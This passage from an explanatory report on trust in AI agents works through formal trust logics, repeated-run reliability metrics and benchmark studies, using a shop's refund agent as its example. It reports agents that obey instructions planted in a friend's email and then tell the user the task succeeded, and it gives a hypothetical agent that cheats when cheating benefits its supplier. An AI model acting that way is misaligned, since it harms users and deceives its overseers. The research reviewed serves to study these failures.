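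Beliefs in this logic are all-or-nothing, which causes a problem in Herzig's definitions of distrust and mistrust. He defines distrust as the belief that the trustee could do the act but will not. He describes mistrust as ignorance about the trustee, but his formula requires only that the trustor lack at least one of three beliefs: that the trustee can perform the act, that it will, and that the act would achieve the goal. An owner who is certain that her agent cannot process gift cards meets that condition, although she is not ignorant. Everyone who distrusts the agent also meets it. A beta curve separates these cases better, because its width shows how much the owner knows.

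All-or-nothing beliefs also hide how doubts add up. Suppose the owner has credence 0.9 that her agent can handle a request and the same credence that it is willing to. Her credence that both are true could be as low as 0.8, if inability and unwillingness never occur together, or as high as 0.9, if they always do. If she counted any credence above 0.85 as a belief, she would believe each claim separately but might not believe that both are true.

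### A game with hidden intentions

To quantify these beliefs, *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) models the trustor and trustee as players in a game. The players' actions and chance determine what happens next. Each player has goals and, at any moment, one intention. In this model an intention corresponds to a rule for choosing actions, so a refund agent can have one whether or not it has a mind.

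The model has two sets of intentions for each player. The *legal* intentions are all those open to the player. The *possible* intentions are the legal ones that the player may actually adopt, given what has happened so far.

The paper's main example comes from a talk by the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice withholds her money, nothing changes. If she invests it with Bob, he turns their $15 into $40 and then either splits it evenly or keeps it all. If both care only about money, Bob will keep the $40, so Alice should not invest.

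Kuipers thinks such payoffs leave too much out. Suppose Bob values Alice's trust, so that gaining it by sharing is worth an extra $5 to him and losing it by keeping the money costs him $20. Sharing is now worth $25 to him and keeping $20, so he should share and Alice should invest.

Huang and colleagues describe what drives Bob more directly. He is either an opportunist, who always keeps the money, or an investor interested in long-term profits. If he is an investor, he shares when his credence that Alice is an active investor exceeds 0.7. His credence starts at 2/3, which is too low. But an active Alice invests with probability 0.9 and a passive one with probability 0.3, so when he sees her invest, Bayes' rule raises it to

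(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 6/7

which is enough for him to share. Alice's decision to rely on Bob therefore affects how he treats her, much as Holton's shopkeeper may make her employee more honest by giving him the till.

Alice can see what Bob does but not his goals or intentions. Her credence that he is an investor is 1/2. She knows that an opportunist would keep the money, and she thinks that an investor would share it with probability 3/4.

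### Competence trust and disposition trust

A history, in this model, is everything that has happened so far, including things that the trustor could not observe, such as which goal Bob has. The trustor has a credence in each history *h* that fits what she has seen. If each intention settles how a player acts, her two kinds of trust in the trustee are

competence trust = Σ P(h) × [highest probability of success, given h, over the legal intentions]

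disposition trust = Σ P(h) × [lowest probability of success, given h, over the possible intentions]

(In the paper's more general version, an intention need not settle the actions, and each probability of success is then the best that the trustor can secure against whatever the other players do.)

After Alice has invested, the calculation looks like this:

| | Bob is an investor | Bob is an opportunist | Total |
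|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's credence | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Best legal intention | share: 1 | share: 1 | competence trust = 1 |
| Worst possible intention | share: 1 | keep: 0 | disposition trust = 1/2 |
| Alice's own estimate that he will share | 3/4 | 0 | credence = 3/8 |

Alice is certain that Bob can share, since even an opportunist is able to. Her disposition trust is only 1/2 because an opportunist never shares.

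The last row contains trust as this report defines it, and Alice should use that number to decide whether to invest. She stands to gain or lose $10, so by Coleman's rule she needs a credence above 1/2. At 3/8 she should withhold her money, because she would get back only $7.50 on average for her $10. If she used her competence trust of 1 instead, she would invest, mistaking what Bob is free to do for what he is likely to do.

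Her credence is lower than her disposition trust, even though disposition trust already assumes the worst, because disposition trust uses the intentions Bob may really have. An investor who has just seen Alice invest has only one intention, which is to share. Alice does not know this and allows a probability of 1/4 that he will keep the money. Disposition trust therefore depends partly on Bob's actual intentions. Huang and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest weighting Bob's intentions by the probabilities Alice gives them. In this game, that would lower her disposition trust to 3/8, the same as her credence.

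Competence trust has its own weakness, because it uses whichever intention is best for each history. Suppose a customer has two cards on file and paid with one of them, but a fault has erased the record of which. The agent can refund either card. Whichever card is right, one of the agent's legal intentions would send the money there, so the owner's competence trust is 1. But the agent would be guessing, so the owner's credence that it will pick the right card should be 0.5. In this sense, a system "can" do a task if a correct action is available to it, even if it has no way of knowing which one.

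For statements that trust is *at most* some number, the paper swaps the highest and lowest probabilities. Competence trust of at most q means that the trustee could bring the probability of success down to q or below. Alice's competence trust that Bob will share is therefore both at least 1 and at most 0, since he is free to share or not.

### How the two are related

Disposition trust can never be higher than competence trust. In any given history, the worst possible intention is no better than any other possible intention. Each possible intention is also legal, so it is no better than the best legal one. Hence

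lowest over possible intentions ≤ highest over legal intentions

Both kinds of trust average these values over the same histories with the same weights, so the inequality also holds for the averages. If disposition trust is at least q, competence trust is too.

The argument requires at least one possible intention. Mathematicians usually set the lowest value of an empty set of probabilities to 1, so a trustee with no possible intentions would automatically get a disposition trust of 1. The paper's model rules this out by giving each player a probability distribution over intentions, which must make at least one possible.

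Disposition trust implies competence trust, but the converse is false. For example, Alice's competence trust in Bob is at least 0.9, but her disposition trust is below 0.9. The implication only relates two numbers, so it does not settle whether someone should test competence or disposition first.

Huang and colleagues prove that when the trustor knows exactly what has happened, competence trust of at least q means that *some* legal intention succeeds with probability at least q, while disposition trust of at least q means that *every* possible intention does. Disposition trust of at least q then implies competence trust of at least q, as long as at least one intention is possible.

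The two kinds of trust can differ even when every legal intention is possible, contrary to the paper's claim that they differ only when the possible intentions are a strict subset of the legal ones. Suppose a moody Bob may share or keep, so that both legal intentions are possible. The best intention gives a probability of 1 and the worst gives 0, so Alice's competence trust is 1 and her disposition trust is 0.

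The two kinds of trust can also be equal when the possible intentions are a strict subset of the legal ones. If Alice were certain that Bob was an investor, only one of his two legal intentions would be possible, and both kinds of trust would be 1. By the formulas, the two are equal exactly when, in every history that the trustor gives any credence, every possible intention does as well as the best legal one.

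The gap between competence trust and disposition trust can help the shop's owner see what to improve. Suppose her agent gets 97% of requests right when it intends to apply the policy and 70% when it intends to please the customer. It is capable of either intention. Her credence is 0.8 that its training rules out the intention to please the customer, and 0.2 that it leaves both intentions possible. Her competence trust is 0.97. Her disposition trust is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.70, or 0.916, which is 0.084 short of certainty. Of that shortfall, 0.03 comes from mistakes the agent would make even with the best intention, and 0.054 comes from her doubts about its intentions.

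The agent that confuses dates gets 0.85 for both kinds of trust because it has only one possible intention. So low disposition trust, despite its name, does not necessarily mean that the trustee is unwilling. The gap between the two trust values is a better measure of unwillingness.

### Where the numbers come from

Both calculations need a list of intentions, and disposition trust is very sensitive to what is on it. Suppose the owner adds a third possible intention, in which the agent rushes through the queue and gets half its requests right. She thinks the agent adopts it once in a million requests. Her credence in the next refund barely changes, but her disposition trust drops from 0.916 to 0.5, because the formula takes the lowest value, however improbable it is. If the agent really has such an intention and she leaves it off the list, her disposition trust stays at 0.916 despite the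 risk.

Huang and colleagues advise modellers to keep the number of possible intentions small, ideally one in each situation, as with Bob. This works in a game with two moves. A refund agent could go wrong in many ways nobody has thought of, so a short list of intentions would make it look more predictable than it is.

The trustor also needs a starting credence in each of the trustee's goals and intentions. In the paper, these credences can come from past experience, personal preferences or social norms, and they are equal where she has no information. Alice's 1/2 for Bob's goals reflects such a lack of information, and applying the formulas adds no evidence about Bob.

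Model checking means determining whether a given model of the players makes a statement such as "Alice will eventually trust Bob with probability at least 0.9" true. Huang and colleagues prove that this problem is undecidable for their full logic, which means that no program can give the right answer for every model and every statement, even if the statements concern only one player's beliefs. A player's beliefs depend on everything she has observed, and in an endless game she can reach infinitely many states of belief.

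Despite this result, Alice's trust after a few moves can still be worked out by hand. Programs can also handle restricted versions of the logic. One version excludes statements that something will always be true or will stay true until something else happens, and it limits how deeply beliefs about beliefs can be nested. For this version, the paper's method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. A much narrower version takes only polynomial time. It could be used to check a statement such as "whenever a refund has gone through, the owner will, with probability at least 0.95, eventually become certain that it has".

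### Checking what an agent can do now

*Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, HHAI 2024) uses no probabilities in its account of what a system can do. It distinguishes *typical* trust, which relies on an agent's record, from *actual* trust, which relies on what the agent can and intends to do in its present situation. The paper gives the example of a delivery vehicle that has completed its past deliveries but whose battery is now too low for the next one.

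Under their definition, a trustor trusts a group of agents to bring about a result if two conditions hold. First, in every situation the trustor cannot tell apart from the real one, the group has a joint course of action that will bring about the result whatever anyone else does. Second, every member of the group intends the result. Because of the second condition, adding a member can destroy trust. If two agents intend to deliver a parcel and a third intends to stop them, someone may trust the pair to deliver it but not all three.

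The vehicle with the low battery gives a trustor good reason to look beyond the record, but she can still use probabilities. If she learns about the battery, she should lower her credence that the next delivery will succeed, because she no longer has grounds to treat it as exchangeable with the earlier ones. Akintunde and colleagues accept that a trustor can use both kinds of trust, for instance by choosing candidates on their records and then checking what each can do.

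The paper's definition is stricter than most owners could accept. If the shop's payment provider might be offline for one refund in a million, the agent cannot guarantee that the refund will go through, so the owner does not have actual trust in the agent. The same is true of an agent that fails half the time. The paper leaves degrees of trust to future work. The advantage is that its version of the problem is decidable, and existing model-checking software should be able to handle it.

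The definition is too lenient in one respect. It requires that a successful action exist in each situation, but not that the agent know which action that is. An agent that has to guess between two cards therefore meets the definition, and Huang and colleagues' formula likewise assigns it a competence trust of 1.

Akintunde and colleagues also assume that every agent's intentions are fixed and publicly declared. This assumption suits a delivery vehicle whose operator has entered its destination. The supplier of a refund agent can declare that the agent intends to apply the policy, but the owner would need evidence that this is true, and much of that evidence would have to come from the agent's record.

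## Measuring ability and reliability from repeated runs

If every refund request appears only once in an agent's record, the owner can work out what share of requests it gets right, but not whether its mistakes come from particular requests or could happen on any of them. To find that out, she has to give the agent the same requests several times.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose she tries two agents on ten test requests. The steady agent gets the same six right and the other four wrong on every run. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of getting each request right, independently on each run. Both have an accuracy of 0.60.

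Repeated runs bring out the difference. If an agent's success rate on a request is θ, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)^k

pass^k = θ^k

Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts at a request, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. The score for a whole test is the average over its requests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a third measure, outcome consistency, as the average of (2θ − 1)² over the requests, where θ is the agent's probability of success on a request. It is 1 for a request that the agent always gets right or always gets wrong, and 0 for one that it gets right half the time.

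| Over five runs | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass@5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

The steady agent deserves more trust with the six requests it gets right, provided the owner knows which ones they are. She can then leave those kinds of request to the agent and give the rest to her staff, as she could with the agent that got every exchange right and every cash refund wrong. She can't divide the work this way with the erratic agent, because it handles no kind of request reliably. Rabanser and colleagues also discuss a refund agent with 60% accuracy and consider the steady kind far more manageable. They add that an erratic agent may give different answers to two customers in the same position, and one of them may sue.

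The erratic agent deserves more trust to produce at least one correct answer in five drafts. This helps if a clerk reads the drafts and can recognise the correct one, but not if the agent pays customers directly, because a correct fifth payment doesn't recover the money from the first four.

Until the owner knows which requests the steady agent can handle, her credence that an agent will get the next request right should be 0.6 for both agents. The steady agent's better pass^5 doesn't help her yet, because it measures success on the *same* request repeated five times. If five customers each bring a request picked at random from the ten kinds, either agent's chance of getting all five right is 0.6^5, or about 0.08.

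She can find out which agent she has by running each of the ten requests twice. The steady agent gives matching results on all ten. The erratic agent's two results match on each request with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, so it has about one chance in 700 of matching on all ten.

### What a few runs can show

In practice the owner doesn't know θ and has to estimate these measures from n runs with c successes. The usual estimate of pass@k, which Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, apply to agents, is

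1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of possible picks that contain at least one success. For example, four runs with two successes contain six pairs of runs. One pair consists of two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 5/6. One pair consists of two successes, so by the same reasoning the estimate of pass^2 is 1/6. Simply putting θ = 2/4 into the definitions would give 0.75 and 0.25. On average, that shortcut makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high.

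A perfect score on a few runs is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent gets a request right five times out of five, the estimate of pass^5 is 1. But an owner who starts from a uniform prior should have a credence of only 6/11, or about 0.55, that the next five runs will all succeed.

Outcome consistency has a similar problem. An agent that gets a request right exactly half the time should score 0, but its five results will usually lean one way by luck, so its measured score averages 0.2. In general, with five runs, a true consistency of C gives an average measured score of 0.2 + 0.8C. A true improvement of 0.10 therefore shows up as 0.08 on average, and the erratic agent's true score of 0.04 would be measured at about 0.23.

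### How often must a system succeed before it "can"?

The simplest definition of ability, a success rate above zero, is too weak for a language model. The model picks each word at random, using probabilities that are never exactly zero, so with enough attempts it could produce any answer. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a model as capable of answering a question only if its success rate exceeds a small number ε, typically between 0.001 and 0.01.

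Checking a threshold that low takes many runs. Kim and colleagues ran their models 256 times on each question. If none of the 256 answers is right, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.012. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 300 failures in a row, and lowering it to 0.001 would take about 3,000.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use two success-rate thresholds to sort tasks into three groups. A task belongs to the "null set" if its success rate is below about 0.023. This threshold is 3/128, because they use 128 runs and, by a statistical rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound on the success rate after n failures and no successes is about 3/n. A task belongs to the "feasible set" if its success rate is at least 1/8, because eight attempts will then produce at least one success on average. Tasks in between are "transitional".

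Wang and colleagues describe tasks in the feasible set as reliably solvable, which is a loose use of "reliably". At a success rate of exactly 1/8, about a third of batches of eight attempts contain no success. A refund agent at that level would mishandle seven requests in eight. The 1/8 threshold is a reasonable test of ability, but it is far below the 0.99 that an owner might require for reliability.

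A third approach scores a system on one of its best runs. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, give a model the same instruction ten times and score each result from 0 to 100. The model's *aptitude* is the 90th percentile of those scores, and its *unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. These measures work well for a summary or a caption, whose quality varies by degree, but they are coarse for tasks that a model simply passes or fails. If a pass scores 100 and a failure scores 0, any number of passes from two to eight in ten runs gives an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, so an agent that succeeds 20% of the time may get the same two scores as one that succeeds 80% of the time.

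These definitions can disagree about the same agent. Suppose an agent resolves a certain kind of dispute correctly 2% of the time. It has the ability under either of Kim and colleagues' values of ε but lacks it under Wang and colleagues' definition, and its aptitude will usually be close to 0. The right cut-off depends on what the measurement is for. A 2% success rate is useless to an owner who wants disputes resolved. But if she wants to know whether the agent can leak the customer file, 2% is far too high, and even 0.1% is a risk if a thief can try a thousand times.

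### When unreliable steps add up to inability

Wang and colleagues also show how low reliability on individual steps can make a model unable to solve the whole task. If a model gets each of a problem's five independent steps right with probability 0.3, it solves the problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.0024. This puts the problem well within the null set, even though the model can do each step. If training raises the probability per step to 0.7, the probability of solving the problem rises to about 0.17, and the problem moves into the feasible set.

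They tested this on invented systems of algebra, so that models could not have memorised the answers. They trained models from three families only on single operations, then gave them 800 problems that each chained two to five operations. The product of a model's success rates on the individual steps predicted its success on the whole problem fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. A refund dispute also has several steps, such as finding the order, reading the policy and working out the amount. An agent that never resolves one correctly may be able to do every step, but fail because small error rates at each step compound.

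Training can also move accuracy and ability in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues compared a small mathematics model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Its accuracy on a 500-problem test rose from 62.6% to 74.8%. After training, it succeeded in more than half of its attempts on most of the problems it had previously solved in 65 to 128 of 256 attempts. But of the problems it had previously solved only one to four times, 17% were never solved after training, and 61% stayed in that range.

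They attribute this to the training method, which learns from differences between several answers to the same question. On a very hard question, all of those answers are usually wrong, so the question has no effect on the update, and easier questions determine how the model changes. Kim and colleagues worked with small models and 256 attempts per problem, so some of the drops to zero may be due to chance. A problem with a success rate of 1% has about an 8% chance of showing no success in 256 runs. Still, an owner should not assume that a new version of her agent can do everything the old one could just because its average has improved.

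### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made one of the broadest attempts to measure the reliability of agents separately from their accuracy. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, five times on each task from two tests. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, with refunds, changed bookings and a written policy. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

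They sort twelve measures into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures |
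| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results |

Their overall reliability score averages the first three. They report safety separately because a rare disaster would almost vanish in an average.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and results, improved noticeably in recent models, but outcome consistency stayed low. Agents chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but took them in a different order. They handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded.

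The encouraging calibration results are of limited help to the shop because all the models were still badly overconfident on τ-bench, the test closest to the refund agent's job. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had some ability to tell which requests they had handled correctly.

Consistency scores also need careful interpretation, because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. If an old model never solves a task and a newer one solves it half the time, the newer model is better, but its consistency on that task is 0, while the old model's is 1. This may partly explain why smaller models often scored as high as larger ones or higher, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest the same explanation for some models that were more consistent on harder tasks. An owner would do better to look at pass^k, which is high only when an agent succeeds repeatedly.

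The τ-bench results are averages over 26 tasks, which can have a standard error of up to about 0.1, so they cannot rule out modest gains in consistency. The GAIA results are more precise because they cover more than six times as many tasks.

Even the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, now have successors, and all of the models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The results therefore show how reliability changed between 2024 and the spring of 2026, but not how reliable the best agents are today.

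### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy unless accuracy is perfect. A model that gets everything right is automatically consistent and can report complete confidence, but they call the case against measuring reliability separately "practically vacuous" for any other model. One model may fail on the same tasks every time, which its owner can learn to avoid, while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues also expect accuracy to stay well short of perfect, because researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

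If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its pass^5 lies between a^5 and *a*. It equals a^5 when the agent has the same success rate on every request, and *a* when the agent always succeeds on some requests and always fails on the rest. The agent's outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)².

| Accuracy | Possible range of pass^5 | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.08 to 0.60 | 0.04 |
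| 0.80 | 0.33 to 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 to 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.96 |

The steady and erratic agents are the two extremes of the top row. An owner who knows only that her agent's accuracy is 0.80 still knows very little about whether it will repeat its successes. If the accuracy is 0.99, she already knows nearly everything she could learn from five repeated runs.

The objection is therefore right about an agent that is already excellent at one fixed job. The argument from harder tests doesn't answer it, because a shop's returns don't get harder to process when researchers publish a new benchmark. But the objection covers only consistency. High accuracy on a test doesn't show what the agent will do when customers word their requests differently or the order system goes down, since the test may include neither. It also doesn't show whether the agent's errors in the remaining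 1% of cases are misspelt names or $10,000 refunds.

Reliability matters more when nobody checks an agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but should not work alone.

### When the customer explains bit by bit

Most tests give a model all the information at once, but customers often give it bit by bit. For example, a customer might write that they want to return some shoes, then mention that the shoes were a gift, and only later say that they have lost the receipt.

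Laban and Hayashi studied how reliability changes when a user reveals an instruction over several messages. They split 600 complete instructions into small pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. They tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, ten times on each split instruction and compared the results with those for the complete instruction.

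Performance fell by an average of 39% across the 15 models in the paper's main table. The caption to the opening figure gives 35%, but the table's scores do not produce that number, whether one averages the models' drops or compares the average scores. Models that received all the pieces of the instruction in a single message kept about 95% of their performance, so splitting the instruction into pieces accounts for little of the drop.

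Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Laban and Hayashi conclude that the models mostly lost reliability rather than ability. The contrast is smaller in points than in percentages, because unreliability started from a lower level. In the gradual conversations, a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart on average. If that is a 112% increase, the gap grew by about 26 points, from about 24. The coarse definition of aptitude also favours their conclusion on the four kinds of task that a model either passes or fails. A model that drops from ten successes in ten to three in ten keeps an aptitude of 100, so the whole loss counts as unreliability.

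Making the models less random didn't make them reliable in gradual conversations. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions fell from about 18 points to 3, but in gradual conversations it stayed near 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Small differences early in a conversation can still change how the rest of it goes.

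These results may also mean that the models could do the tasks dependably but misread what the user wanted. An agent told only about the shoes has to guess the rest, and it may guess differently in each run. Some of Laban and Hayashi's findings support this reading. The models tended to propose a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and kept their first answer even after the user had supplied the missing facts.

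If missing information explained the whole drop in scores, supplying it should reverse the drop. Laban and Hayashi tested this by adding a final message that repeated everything the user had said. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 with complete instructions, 59 when the instructions came gradually, and 77 when the gradual conversation ended with the summary. The summary recovered about half of the loss, though some of that recovery may be due to the extra attempt. The other half remained even though the model now had all the facts in one place. Misread intent can explain that half only if the early misreading still affects the model's answer after the summary.

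Both explanations affect the owner's credence in the same way. If half her customers explain their requests bit by bit, she should expect a higher rate of botched refunds than in a test with complete requests. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the agent guesses too early, she can make it collect the order number, the reason and the payment method before it decides anything.

### Capability and reliability bands

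Lia and Dipta use repeated runs to study a different kind of difficulty. Their benchmark, BackDrop, takes 618 everyday tasks in simulated apps and adds complications to the surroundings without changing the tasks. For example, a user might ask the agent to set a new password, and a friend might email to suggest a different one. Other versions hide an instruction in a record, include a request for changes in an app that the task doesn't need, or return an error that leaves it unclear whether an action went through. An agent that repeats a payment after such an error may pay twice.

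They describe each model by a band. Its lower end is the share of tasks the model solves on every one of four attempts, and its upper end is the share it solves at least once. In an invented example of theirs, a model starts with a pass rate of 90% and drops to 60%. The band shows which of several things has happened:

| | Solved every time | Solved at least once | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 90% | 90% |
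| Only capability lost | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Only reliability lost | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| Some of both lost | 30% | 80% | 60% |

Bands can be compared only when they come from the same number of attempts. The erratic refund agent's band would run from 13% to 97% over four attempts and from under 1% to nearly 100% over ten, even though the agent had not changed.

Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% when all the kinds of trouble were added. For the 13 models that made four attempts, Lia and Dipta found that capability fell more than reliability, the opposite of Laban and Hayashi's result. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models, solved 96% of the tasks at least once in the clean version but only 44% with the trouble added. It also became less consistent, as its band widened from 9 points to 27. The weakest models' bands narrowed, but only because they had almost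 no tasks left that they solved every time.

The two studies disagree partly because they made the tasks harder in different ways. In an unclear conversation, an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on another depending on an early guess, whereas a friend's email is there on every attempt, so an agent inclined to obey it will fail every time. Messages of this kind did the most damage and reduced the models' passes by an average of 42%. In just over half of the runs where an agent read such a message, it followed the instructions and told the user that the task had succeeded.

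"Capability" is probably not the right word for what these agents lost. An agent that sets the friend's password is able to set the user's, as it showed in the clean version, but it lacks the right disposition. Four failures in four attempts show that the agent doesn't do the task under those conditions, but they can't show whether it is unable to or inclined to do something else. Telling these apart requires changing what the agent is responding to, as Lia and Dipta did by running every task with and without the email.

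The study also covers models that were not yet available to Rabanser and colleagues. Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of the clean tasks at least once in four attempts, and 61% of the troubled ones. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate fell the least, from 91% to 73%. But Lia and Dipta ran Astra only once per task, so they have no band for it. The 73% could mean that Astra always solves the same three quarters or so of the troubled tasks, or that it solves each of them about three times in four.

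### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below a chosen level. This length, measured by the time a skilled person needs, is the model's horizon at that success rate. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about 3 hours. For an 80% success rate, tasks therefore have to be about a fifth as long as for a 50% rate. The true gap between the two horizons could be larger, because METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

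The 50% and 80% horizons both come from average success across different tasks, so we can't treat the 50% horizon as a measure of ability and the 80% horizon as a measure of reliability. An agent could average 50% by succeeding every time on half the tasks and failing every time on the rest, or by succeeding on about half its runs of each task.

The gap between the horizons hints that some of the model's failures depend on the particular task. If the model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, and tasks of the same length were equally hard, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. The measured figure is 3 hours, so the success rate falls earlier than these assumptions predict and then declines more slowly. This would happen if some short tasks were too hard for the model while some long ones suited it well. If so, someone who learned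 which tasks it tends to fail could trust it with longer work than the 80% horizon suggests.

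## Whether ability must be established before reliability

An owner who measures ability and reliability separately still has to decide where to begin. It seems natural to find out whether an agent can process refunds at all before asking how often it gets them right. But someone who says that ability "must come first" could mean any of four things:

- Logical: nothing can be reliable at a task that it cannot do.
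- Evidential: tests tell the owner nothing about reliability until she has settled whether the agent has the ability.
- Conceptual: "can" is the simpler idea, and reliability adds something to it.
- Practical: it is sensible to test for ability first because such a test is cheap.

### A prior that allows for inability

A beta distribution gives no probability to θ = 0, so an owner who suspects that her agent cannot do the job needs a split prior. She puts half her credence on θ = 0 and spreads the other half evenly over the rates above zero. With thresholds of 0 for ability and 0.99 for reliability, she starts with a credence of 0.5 in ability and 0.005 in reliability.

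An agent with θ = 0 never succeeds, so one genuine success eliminates that half of the prior. From then on, her calculation is the same as with a uniform prior. After n successes and no failures,

P(θ > 0.99) = 1 − 0.99^(n+1)

If she sees only failures, the hypothesis that the agent is unable gains ground. It gives n failures in a row a probability of 1, while the other half of the prior gives them an average probability of 1/(n + 1). Hence, after n failures and no successes,

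P(θ > 0) = [1/(n + 1)] / [1 + 1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

| Record | Credence in ability | Credence in reliability | Credence that the next refund will be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| 1 success | 1 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 10 successes | 1 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 298 successes | 1 | 0.95 | 0.997 |
| 10 failures | 1/12 | almost 0 | 0.007 |

One success shows that the agent has the ability in this thin sense, but reaching a credence of 0.95 in its reliability takes 298 successes without a failure.

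### The case for starting with ability

The logical claim is true on these definitions. Any θ above 0.99 is also above zero, and if one claim entails another, the rules of probability forbid a higher credence in the first than in the second. In every row of the table, credence in reliability is therefore no higher than credence in ability. (Disposition trust entails competence trust for a similar reason.)

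Establishing ability first can also save money. Suppose an auditor charges a flat $1,500 to test whether an agent is reliable, and the owner can try ten requests herself for $10. If all ten fail, she drops the agent and saves the fee. On her prior, this happens with probability 6/11, so trying them first saves her about $800 on average. She will sometimes drop an agent that has the ability, but an agent that fails ten times in a row almost certainly does not succeed 99% of the time.

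The saving depends on how the auditor charges. If he charged $5 per request and stopped at the first failure, an agent without the ability would cost her only $5, and ten requests of her own would save nothing. (She might not want him to stop there, since an agent with one failure can still reach a credence of 0.95 in reliability, though it then needs 471 successes.)

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023) uses a similar order to study systems that plan a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance. Its method first learns which effects each action can have, ignoring their probabilities. This rules out many candidate models of the system before the method estimates how often each effect occurs. The order makes the search easier, but it doesn't imply that the frequencies would be meaningless without it.

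Staged accounts of trust can also seem to support establishing ability first. In *The Levels of Trust*, Goldhaber describes what people should expect from AI advisers at three levels. The object level concerns the answers, which should be factual, reliable and comprehensive. A chatbot should say that Paris is the capital of France, do so every time, and mention if a civil war has left Paris the capital in name only. The process level concerns how the system arrives at its answers. People should be able to check them, and the system should present competing views fairly and either stay neutral or, like a lawyer, be open about whose side it is on. The system level concerns what happens when companies or governments have reasons to manipulate the adviser.

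Goldhaber does not claim that anyone has to establish that a system is factual before establishing that it is reliable, although "factual" comes before "reliable" in this list, much as ability would come before reliability. Goldhaber puts both at the object level and defines reliability as a track record of factual answers.

The levels are more useful as a warning about what a good record can miss. One of Goldhaber's examples is a system that answers truthfully 99% of the time and gives a biased answer in the 1% of cases where it matters. Suppose a refund agent cheats only on the one request in a hundred where cheating benefits its supplier. If the shop's owner tests it on 298 requests drawn at random from real ones, she has a 95% chance of including at least one of these. If she writes the test requests herself, she may not think to include any. Testing for ability first wouldn't help, because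 the agent is able to handle those requests correctly.

### One trial can bear on both

The table shows that the evidential claim is false. A single successful refund raises the owner's credence in ability from 0.5 to 1 and her credence in reliability from 0.005 to 0.02. The increase is proportionally larger for reliability, where her credence quadruples. She can start her run of 298 requests straight away, and the first success will establish ability.

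These figures assume that she can recognise a success. Suppose the clerk who grades the refunds wrongly passes 2% of the botched ones but never fails a correct one. An agent without the ability now passes a check with probability 0.02. The other half of the prior gives a pass an average probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.51. After one pass, her credence in ability is

0.51 / (0.51 + 0.02) ≈ 0.96

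The owner's probability that the agent is able is no longer 1, and no number of passes will make it exactly 1. If she had to be certain of the agent's ability before she could learn about its reliability, she could never start.

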